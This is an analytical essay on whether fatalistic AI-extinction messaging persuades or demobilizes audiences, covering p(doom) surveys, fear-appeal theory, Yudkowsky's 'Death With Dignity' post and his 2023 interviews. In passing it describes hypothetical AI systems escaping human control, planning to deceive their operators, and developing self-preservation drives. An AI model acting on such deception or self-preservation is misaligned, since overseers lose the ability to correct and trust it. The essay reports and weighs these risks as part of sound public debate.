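# Fatalistic AI doom messaging: does hopelessness persuade audiences or demobilize them?

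## What fatalistic AI messaging is and how it could affect an audience

A fatalistic message warns that a bad outcome is nearly certain and says or implies that people can do little about it. In the debate over artificial intelligence, that outcome is human extinction, and the best-known people giving such warnings come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, gave the outlook its usual name, "Death With Dignity", in a 2022 post. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics expect such messages to make people give up or stop listening. Defenders reply that anyone who thinks the odds are that bad should say so.

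Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In an account of its strategy, MIRI (2024) expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems soon and thinks alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough to stop those systems from escaping control and ending human life.

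### How far estimates differ

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They disagree about what counts as "doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The estimates also cover different periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability at more than 10% over the next decade. Many other estimates don't specify a period.

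Even allowing for that, the numbers spread over nearly the whole scale. These are some of the estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025):

| Person | Role | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% |
| Paul Christiano | Former head of alignment at OpenAI | 46% |
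| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher, Turing Award winner | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher, Nobel Prize winner | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | AI researcher, founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% |

Nobody has a method for calculating these figures. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

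Surveys show what less famous researchers think. The largest that asked directly about extinction dates from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the research group wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and heard back from 2,778, or 15%. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers: Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the answers and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. (Someone who asks a chatbot instead will get a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the same question to 241 language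 models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.)

Some researchers object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, arguing that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". AI Impacts has responded to a related criticism, that worried people were more likely to take part. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence against self-selection but a weaker answer to Dietterich's objection, because a question that names extinction may prompt people to give it a probability of a few percent even if they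 had never taken the idea seriously.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said the results were forthcoming, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026. More recent polls of experts cover other questions. Scribner reproduces a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts estimate a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping frontier development, but this is a view on policy and not an updated p(doom).

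Part of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The sample was small and the response rate was 10%, but the pattern fits the table above, where the extremes look more like answers to different questions than different readings of the same evidence.

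Only a small minority put the chance of AI doom above 95%. In Kauk's reanalysis, at most one in twenty researchers went above 70%. An audience that hears Yudkowsky's number can easily find a well-qualified person whose estimate is far lower.

### Probability, power and tone

A high number does not make a message fatalistic. A speaker also decides what to say about people's power to change the outcome, and in what tone to say it. Consider three invented sentences:

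- "AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody can stop it."
- "AI will almost certainly kill everyone if companies keep building it, and governments can stop them with a treaty."
- "They are about to kill my children and yours, so ring your senator tonight and make them stop!"

All three messages treat extinction as the likely result of the present course. Only "nobody can stop it" is fatalistic, and a speaker could say it calmly. The plea to call a senator expresses the most fear of the three, but it also gives listeners the most to do.

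Researchers who study fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing the harm that will follow if people ignore their advice, call these parts threat and efficacy. Threat is how severe a danger is and how likely it is to reach the audience. Efficacy is the belief that a recommended action works (response efficacy) and that one can take it, either alone (self-efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy). For example, a voter might be sure that a treaty would prevent extinction and that they can call a senator, but doubt that enough other voters will call too. That voter has response efficacy and self-efficacy but lacks collective efficacy.

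A bare p(doom) leaves all of this out, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that humanity survives only if governments sign a treaty to halt development and the treaty works. Then:

p(doom) = 1 − (chance that governments sign × chance that the treaty works)

Suppose two speakers believe that only a treaty could prevent an AI catastrophe. The first is certain the treaty would work but gives governments only a 5% chance of signing it. The second is certain they will sign but gives the treaty a 5% chance of working. Both therefore have a p(doom), or estimated probability of catastrophe, of 95%. The first has an excellent reason to campaign, because each percentage point added to the chance of signing lowers the risk by one point. The second sees campaigning as useless because governments will sign anyway. A listener who hears only "95%" can't tell whether the speaker thinks campaigning would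 help.

It also matters whether the number allows for people's efforts to prevent the outcome. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard talk for a probability on the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone can answer 95% to that question and still be optimistic if they expect governments to step in. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. When listeners or headline writers leave out the condition, they turn a warning about a course of action into a prediction.

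MIRI's own statements come close to fatalism. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) says the organization had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. In its strategy account from earlier that year, MIRI calls giving up a mistake, but also says that policy efforts seem very unlikely to save humanity and that every other plan looks worse. This falls short of outright fatalism because the policy efforts MIRI recommends have some chance of success and it is changing its work to pursue them. But a listener could reasonably conclude that little can help.

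A message can, however, give a modest probability of extinction and still offer very little hope. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, along with his estimate of more than 10%, said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That message is not fatalistic, since it does not present extinction as nearly certain, but it gives a listener less sense of efficacy than the invented sentence about a treaty does.

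### What an audience might do with the message

Speakers presumably want audiences to believe their warnings and then act. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, announced straight after winning the Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he later began setting up an institute for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives two reasons for the move: fear that AI could kill everyone, and doubt that the kind of mathematics Tsimerman enjoyed had much of a future. His move was therefore not purely a response to a warning. Gowers did not share Tsimerman's level of worry, but he joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be and thought the stakes high enough to find out. He adds that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved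 would exceed eight million. This argument depends on how much mathematicians could reduce the risk, and it applies at almost any p(doom).

Resignation means accepting the forecast and ceasing to act on it, while dismissal means not acting because one rejects the forecast or the person who makes it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rejects both the forecast and the people who make it. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and suspects that people in the industry profit from the alarm, which draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. She was responding to Hubinger's 10%, so a speaker can be dismissed without claiming near-certainty.

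Resignation and dismissal can both produce demobilization, a fall in the audience's willingness to act. They look alike from the outside because neither group acts, but they probably call for different remedies. A resigned listener already accepts the danger but lacks a reason to think that effort would help. A dismissive listener distrusts the forecaster, and so will have little interest in any treaty the forecaster recommends.

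Demobilization is also hard to detect because it is a fall in people's willingness to act. A person who was never going to write to a politician has not been demobilized. A single poll cannot detect this fall, since researchers have to compare the same people before and after a message, or people who received it with people who did not.

Polls show that belief, concern, support for policy and action are separate outcomes. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares this with another result from the same survey, that 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and raises the question of how the belief affects people who hold it. The contrast is weak evidence of resignation, because one person's boycott of chatbots would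 not alter the risk, and somebody who uses them every day may still vote for a candidate who promises to regulate them.

People may also hold this belief less firmly than the 53% figure suggests. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the public put the probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert. It is odd that most people would call the destruction of humanity likely when the public gives a lesser disaster only about a one-in-three chance. But the samples and questions differed, and people who tick "somewhat likely" may not have a particular number in mind.

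Experts can also be concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI while thinking that people overstate them. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Nor do people have to believe that AI will cause extinction to support policies on it. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before extinction became a mainstream topic, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that they wanted development slowed but not stopped.

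A single message can therefore push these outcomes in opposite directions. A listener whose p(doom) goes from 10% to 95% after an interview has been persuaded. If the same interview convinces that listener that calling a senator is pointless, it has also made them less likely to act. In an experiment that measured only belief, this would count as a success. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about probability, confidence and whether AI risk should be a global priority, but not about what they intended to do.

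### Three audiences

The effect also depends on the audience, because people differ in what they can do about the danger. Alignment researchers can work on the problem directly, but they are a small group even within AI. About 9% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and a third of the sample had at most heard of the alignment problem. Members of the general public can vote, donate, protest or write to a representative, but each of these achieves little unless many others join in. Policymakers can pass laws and negotiate treaties, so they have more direct power than anyone else outside the companies.

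The same message can discourage one audience and motivate another. An alignment researcher would take "Nobody will solve alignment in time" to mean that years of work will probably come to nothing, while for a senator it may be the best available argument for a halt. MIRI itself went from this pessimism to arguing for a halt when it shifted its main effort from technical research and technical audiences to policymakers and the public.

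Policymakers have also already heard the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI's chief executive describes a 2023 forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened by asking those present for their p(doom). *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 40% of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. That sample is too small to represent governments in general.

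The same number can mean different things to these groups. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug, and by that standard 10% is intolerable. Speakers cannot easily address one group without the other. Hubinger posted his estimate on X in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views within days. Alignment researchers, senators and people with no previous interest in AI all read Hubinger's estimate.

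## The 2022 "Death With Dignity" post and its measure of success

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers read. He wrote for people who already knew the field, mentioning other researchers' projects without explaining them and defining success with a logarithm.

Yudkowsky predicts that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that everyone will die as a result. He writes that MIRI had failed and nobody else was close to succeeding. His most detailed example is Chris Olah's work on making the insides of AI systems understandable to people. Yudkowsky expects this work, at best, to let somebody at the AI company DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do and nobody would know, because spotting a dangerous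 plan does not show how to build a system without one. The managers would then carry on, since the warning would be uncertain and rival projects would be close behind.

Yudkowsky doesn't think persuasion would help much either, so he rules out a political rescue as well as a technical one. He writes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. In 2024, MIRI was less dismissive of politics and made policy change and public communication its top priority.

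### The proposal

A forecast like this makes it hard to stay motivated, because doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% still leaves it at roughly 0%. Yudkowsky therefore suggests aiming instead, "especially on an emotional level", to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, it would be more dignified if the managers of the fatal project overruled a warning than if nobody had tried to produce one. He thinks MIRI's research added dignity even though it failed, because without it people would have faced the end wondering whether a serious effort might have been enough.

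Yudkowsky uses "dying with dignity" to mean nearly the opposite of the acceptance it usually suggests, as when a patient declines further treatment. Much of the post answers questions from an imagined reader, who first asks whether dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, since that would not improve the odds. But he also says he is taking some time off and trying a little less hard, having partly burned himself out when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%.

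One reader's summary of the post explains why Yudkowsky proposed a new goal instead of telling people to be more hopeful. Someone who can't bear to work on a hopeless task can change either their beliefs or their goal. Falsely believing that the task will succeed distorts their other beliefs and leads to bad decisions, while adopting a new goal close to the original does less damage.

The post offers some hope, though Yudkowsky warns readers not to rely on it. His picture of the situation might be wrong in a way that makes survival easier, and people who had made a serious effort would then be better placed to benefit. He calls this kind of surprise a miracle, and adds that most surprises make survival harder. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket tends to explode earlier than they feared rather than reach its target on half the fuel.

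The post is fatalistic about the outcome but less so about individual effort. A researcher who accepts it can still believe that good work improves the odds, which is a kind of response efficacy. But Yudkowsky denies that the improvement will be large enough to save anyone.

### How much of it was a joke

The post's April Fool's Day date gave readers a reason to discount it, and Yudkowsky encouraged them. In question 6, an imagined reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he answers, before calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. Some readers were unsure what he meant. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter gathering called the Secular Solstice, Speyer quotes the post's definition of dignity and admits to not knowing how seriously to take it.

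The post was almost entirely serious. To clear up confusion about it, a colleague at MIRI wrote a comment, endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that only the title and the answer to question 6 were jokes. According to the comment, "death with dignity" makes no sense as an organization's strategy because it combines a forecast with a way of staying motivated, and the answer to question 6 presents a sincere post as a prank. The colleague said the rest states Yudkowsky's views with no more exaggeration than usual. This fits what Yudkowsky had already said seriously in a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, that preparing for an unknown miracle probably meant trying to die with more dignity.

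The title also attributed one man's outlook to a whole organization. The colleague said MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and would not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Its research leaders generally considered humanity's chances very low, but the researchers did not all agree. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, the five who answered put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

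One commenter complained that saying "April fool" about something you believe is still a lie. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that April 1 is a good day to say things that can only be said in literally false words. This defense is weak because several people in the thread could not tell which parts he believed. The colleague had objected to the title before publication and later called it a mistake.

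### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky defines dignity as a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p divided by (1 − p), and the log odds in base 2 are:

log₂(p / (1 − p))

Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits. Even odds of survival count as 0 bits, a 0.1% chance as about −10, and a 99.9% chance as about +10. A project earns one bit of dignity if it makes the odds of survival twice what they would have been without it. When the probability of survival is tiny, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the probability, which is why Yudkowsky can describe a project that takes survival "from 0% to 0%" as adding one bit.

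In terms of lives, however, one bit can be worth very different amounts:

| Survival before | Survival after | Gain in log odds | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% | 2% | 1 bit | 1 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 1 bit | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1 bit | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 1 bit | 4.7 points |

The probability of survival, plotted against its log-odds in bits, forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky calls this the logistic success curve and places humanity in its "basement", the flat lower end, where even excellent work does not visibly raise that probability.

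Starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, the first five bits raise it to only about 3%, but another five raise it to just over 50%. The imagined reader asks whether enough bits of dignity would mean that people did not die at all. Yudkowsky agrees that they would in principle, but in practice he expects that a few projects will contribute a few bits, worse-than-expected news will cancel them out, and everyone will die.

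Under this formula, "0%" can't be literal, because a probability of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, and doubling zero leaves zero. Yudkowsky's colleague took the figure to mean a chance too low for anyone to estimate exactly, and low enough that a lot of progress might still not raise it to 10%. The colleague would have been astonished to hear Yudkowsky say one in a billion, but not one in 100,000. That leaves a wide range, since humanity is 10 bits short of even odds at one in 1,000 and nearly 17 bits short at one in 100,000.

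### The objection from expected value

People who care about surviving should presumably choose whatever makes survival most likely. A commenter pointed out that someone trying to maximize the expected log odds of survival will sometimes choose something else.

For example, suppose a donor gives equal weight to two worldviews, a pessimistic one in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and an optimistic one in which it has a 50% chance. Project A adds one bit only if the pessimistic view is right, and Project B adds one bit only if the optimistic view is right. Each has a one-in-two chance of adding a bit, so each raises expected log odds by half a bit, and a donor who counts bits is indifferent between them. But Project A raises the expected chance of survival by half of 0.1 points, or 0.05 points, while Project B raises it by half of 16.7 points, or about 8.3 points, which is more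 than 160 times as much.

In the commenter's own example, a person maximizing expected log odds would choose the lower chance of survival. The choice is between a survival chance of exactly 0.5% and a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its two possible log odds average −8.3 bits, against −7.6 bits for the fixed 0.5%. The same person would sometimes avoid learning things. If they think the chance is 0.55% overall, their log odds are −7.5 bits. If they then plan to find out whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, their expected log odds drop to −8.3 bits, even though finding out doesn't lower the chance of survival and might help them plan.

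Both problems come from calculating log odds within each possibility and then averaging. Averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result to log odds always favors the option with the higher chance of survival, because log odds rise whenever probability does. By this method, Project A adds about 0.004 bits and Project B about 0.58. The commenter accepted that the measure was harmless when people used it this way, but it then recommends exactly what ordinary probability would.

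Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short run, and he compared the situation to gambling. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet has a positive expected return, but after ten of them the gambler has only about a one-in-840 chance of not being bankrupt. It is better to stake a fraction each time and be able to keep betting. Similarly, he argued, people whose chances are very low should collect improvements that multiply their odds, as long as they expect more such opportunities and do not expect any single project to add a large amount of probability at once. He agreed that the long-run goal is absolute probability.

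The commenter also replied that anyone who expects to collect ten more bits should already think survival is about as likely as not, and so should not give a figure of 0.1% today. The objection only partly applies to Yudkowsky, because he measures dignity against what would otherwise have happened. A researcher can add a bit in that sense without raising anyone's forecast, if the forecast already assumed that the researcher would do the work.

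His defense still doesn't help the undecided donor. It applies to somebody who is sure that humanity is on the low, flat part of the curve, where no single project adds much probability. The donor thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity is on the steep part, where one project can add 16.7 points, and should care a great deal about that. Yudkowsky seems to have reasoned the same way. If bits were all that counted, a bit would have been worth the same at any time, but he says he worked hardest when survival looked like an even bet, because the curve was steeper then and those times matter more.

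### What the log scale is good for

Even so, log odds are useful, and one defender in the thread liked them despite disagreeing with most of the post's claims about AI. They let people with very different p(doom)s agree about how valuable a piece of work is. Suppose researchers solve a problem that everybody regards as extremely important. An optimist might lower their p(doom) from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist from 99% to 98%. Although the optimist would say the work halved the risk and the pessimist would say it barely changed it, their log odds of survival improved by similar amounts, 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits. They disagree about how high the risk was to begin with rather than about the value of the research.

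Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Finding the first digit gives 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine of ten possibilities. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials, which leaves 6.6 bits to find, and the other thinks it has ten, which leaves nearly 30.

There is also a simple model in which research really does add a constant number of bits. Suppose that alignment succeeds only if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows exactly how good the research will turn out to be, but its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with center m and spread s. Then, using natural logarithms:

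log odds of success = (m − T) / s

Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the value of T. An optimist who thinks the threshold is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will therefore give the work the same credit, provided they agree on s. The model applies when success comes from steady improvement rather than one lucky discovery.

The scale doesn't show whether gaining a bit is worth the effort. Speyer connects this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something terrible if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the harm is big enough, multiplying it by its tiny probability still seems to justify paying. Speyer worries that if humanity's chances are so low that we need logarithms to track them, then working for survival because the future could be wonderful is the same mistake. Whether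 it is depends on how low the chances are. Speyer also notes that wearing a seatbelt makes sense even though the chance of a serious crash on a short trip is around one in a hundred million. And if an extra 0.1% chance of survival is worth more than eight million expected lives, as Gowers calculated, then we can see without logarithms that going from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth a great deal.

So the scale mainly helps with morale, by giving a discouraged researcher a number that visibly goes up. Whether that works depends on the person. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts the goal of maximizing log odds for the sake of argument but describes the idea of dying with dignity as depressing.

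### Plans that assume a miracle

Yudkowsky worried about what else discouraged people might do. He imagined a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, even though it will almost certainly fail, because otherwise everybody is dead. The serious argument for doing this is that if survival is possible only in worlds where the scheme works, then anyone's choices matter only in those worlds.

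Yudkowsky replies that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They meet another unwelcome possibility, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it is false as well. Somebody who makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being right, is planning for a world that has less than a 0.1% chance of being real. He says that if the argument justified any convenient assumption, it would justify exactly one in a lifetime.

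He also thinks it misdescribes how people might survive. He thinks a surprise that nobody specified in advance is much more likely to help them than the particular miracle somebody bet on, so it makes sense to build things that would be useful after many kinds of surprise. In the November 2021 discussion, he gave the example of a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing the results. He thought any world that got a miracle would probably need such a group to take advantage of it.

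Yudkowsky is much less convincing when he estimates the odds of untested plans. He says that if a scheme in a complicated and untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%, and that even one that seemed certain to him might have a 50% chance. It is reasonable to lower the odds for untested plans, since developers may not get a second try with superintelligence. But he offers no evidence for lowering them that far, and a reader who lowered them less would reach a less hopeless forecast.

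### The case against desperate acts

Yudkowsky argues that people who believe the world is ending should be less willing to abandon ordinary ethics, not more. He says people break their principles because they expect to gain something, and he doesn't think any extreme and unethical act would save the world. Even someone who would break their principles for a large enough gain, he argues, shouldn't do it for so little.

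His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people automatically consider the insurance costs, the likelihood of arrest, the loss of trust and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. Others consider only the poor people who receive the money. He tells the second group to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behavior. But people who overlook consequences may not realize it, and so may not recognize themselves in his description.

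The log scale strengthens his argument, although he doesn't spell this out. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% may feel they have nothing left to lose. If a reckless act cuts that chance to 0.05%, the loss looks trivial in percentage points, but on the log scale it is a full bit, as much as a successful project would have added.

Yudkowsky applied a similar test in the comments when a reader asked about risky, previously rejected last-resort strategies. He said he was much more cheerful about the ones that don't "explode when the passes fail" and take the remaining hope with them. The reader suggested using mass propaganda to bring about, among other things, a halt to the supply of computer chips. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, or to save the world even if it bought another three or six years, and the reader conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky summarized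 the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway, while also damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle. The reader then suggested enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted there was time but thought it worth starting, as "a bit more dignified".

This case against desperate acts has a gap because it relies on the reader accepting that nothing extreme would work. Yudkowsky allows that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if the world were really going to be saved. A reader who accepts his forecast but trusts their own scheme more than he would could think they had found the exception. He knew that people might accept his forecast but not his restraint. When the imagined reader says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, he answers that he failed to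 teach them what he knows. He published anyway because he judged that people were more likely to survive if they could discuss the danger plainly.

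## What general audiences were told, from the 2023 interviews to the 2026 campaign

Early in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky began talking to people outside alignment research. In February he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. In March he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME and spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman for an episode titled *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him in April. He also gave a six-minute TED talk that year, and a forum user posted the text as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

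The forecast was grim every time, but he gave these audiences different accounts of what could prevent it and what they could do:

| Appearance | How likely is doom? | What could prevent it? | What can the audience do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless | Survival requires Yudkowsky to be wrong | Probably only an unforeseen technical idea | Avoid making things worse |
| TIME | Everyone dies if development goes ahead | A worldwide shutdown, backed by force | Nothing specific, as the demands are for governments |
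| Fridman | Young people should not expect long lives | Yudkowsky being wrong | Be ready to help if he is |
| Patel | "We are all going to die" | A shutdown, then work on making people smarter | No clear answer |
| TED | "We all just die" | An international ban, which he does not expect | Nothing specific |

### Bankless

The hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to discuss ChatGPT and then move on to crypto. Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT was harmless but some later system would be smart enough to kill everyone. When Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, he replied, "It looks like me being wrong." He compared AI companies to programmers who set out to write a secure operating system while doubting that security is hard, and said their chance of success is effectively zero.

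He used an analogy to explain why governments would probably not help. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of a billion pounds of laundry detergent, smaller heaps produced gold, and nobody could calculate how big a heap would set fire to the atmosphere. Politicians might agree to control detergent if scientists all named the same fatal amount, but with AI nobody can name the amount. He therefore thought any hope would come from a technical solution, because technical problems are at least solvable in principle. He said that people hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem.

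Yet he saw very little role for listeners in the technical work. He said that somebody with a rare gift for finding security flaws might try alignment, but that most newcomers came up with the same few bad solutions. Donors could trust MIRI not to waste their money, he said, although he wasn't sure what he would do with another $50 million. Education could make more people aware of the danger, "but then what do they do?" Asked what he wanted people to take away from the episode, he requested only that they not make things worse. He expected the interview to do more harm than good, because it would attract people with clever ideas that didn't work.

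Yudkowsky had seen a warning backfire before. When Elon Musk attended a conference about AI risk, Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people had finally noticed the danger. The result was OpenAI, whose original plan to share its technology openly he considered close to the worst possible response. He said 2015 was the year he did his crying late at night.

The hosts recorded an introduction warning people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. Adams said he was shaken, and that he appreciated Yudkowsky's honesty as a patient might appreciate a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. He wanted to refute the claims but didn't know enough to try. Hoffman said he was the sort of person who shrugs and gets on with life, though by the end of the interview he too had run out of things to say. The hosts dropped their questions about crypto because these now seemed pointless.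 The show always closes with suggestions for action. Adams was unsure where to send people and settled on MIRI's website.

This hardly counts as demobilization, since neither man had been working on AI risk and they brought Yudkowsky back to answer listeners' questions. But both were sympathetic, and they noticed that he had given them a terrible forecast and almost nothing to do about it.

Yudkowsky did say he would fight until the end, which he wouldn't do with literally zero hope, and he called this going down fighting with dignity. Readers of the 2022 post would have recognized the phrase, but Bankless listeners heard it without the post's definition of "dignity" as an improvement in humanity's odds. Of his 2023 appearances, this one best fits the definition of a fatalistic message, since he presented extinction as nearly certain and said he knew of no winning strategy.

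### The TIME article

About a month later, he made a political demand after all. In TIME, he wrote that friends had told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, said maybe nobody should build such a system. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he had spent 20 years failing to get such a sensible answer from people inside the industry.

An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky thought this was far too short, since making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the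 limit as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, governments should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

This forecast was about as frightening as the one on Bankless, but it was conditional. He wrote that everyone will die if humanity goes ahead, and that a child named Nina would have a chance to live if governments adopted his policy.

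On Bankless, Yudkowsky had treated both the chance that governments would sign a treaty and the chance that it would work as close to zero. In TIME, he still thought governments were unlikely to act, but he described a policy that might work and some evidence that the public was open to it. He also gave fear a purpose, arguing that such a large demand could succeed only if policymakers realized that their own children would die otherwise.

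The article is therefore the best example from 2023 of a grim message that is not fatalistic. It has two weaknesses as a call to action. First, all its demands are for governments, so a reader who agreed with every word would have response efficacy but little sense of what to do personally. Second, he asked for a great deal. Some readers will think no government would ever risk a nuclear war over a data center. If they also believe him that nothing smaller would work, they will conclude that extinction is unavoidable, even though he didn't write that.

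### The same demand with less hope

Patel recorded his interview the day after the TIME article came out, and began by asking what the article was meant to achieve, since governments probably wouldn't agree to a shutdown. Yudkowsky said he had assumed that a shutdown had no popular support, but that his friends' reports had made him less sure. He added that it would "lack dignity" not even to say what ought to be done. He was still partly applying the standard from the 2022 post, that an attempt can be worth making even if it is almost certain to fail.

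He also hoped a shutdown would give scientists time to find ways to make people more intelligent. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, but he hoped smarter people would have a better chance. He called this idea a "Hail Mary pass", after the long, desperate throw an American football team makes as time runs out. His other examples included training people with brain scanners to notice when they were rationalizing, filling Twitter with a billion sensible and charitable chatbots, and copying human brains into computers. He said a sane planet would shut AI down and work on human intelligence, but he didn't think ours was sane.

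The Bankless hosts had mostly accepted what Yudkowsky told them, but Patel argued with him for much of a conversation that lasted about four hours. Patel suggested, among other things, that an AI trained on human writing might end up with something like human motives. Yudkowsky granted that this could make a good outcome ten times more likely, but said the chance would go from 0% to 0%, the same phrase he had used in 2022. Patel objected that telling people to be wary is different from telling them there is no hope.

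This was their main disagreement. Patel thought people know too little about intelligence to be so sure of doom. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is not a reason for hope, because most of the things a powerful and poorly understood AI might want would leave no room for human beings. He thought someone who has no idea what such a system will want should therefore expect to die. A listener who accepts this can no longer take comfort in the thought that nobody really knows.

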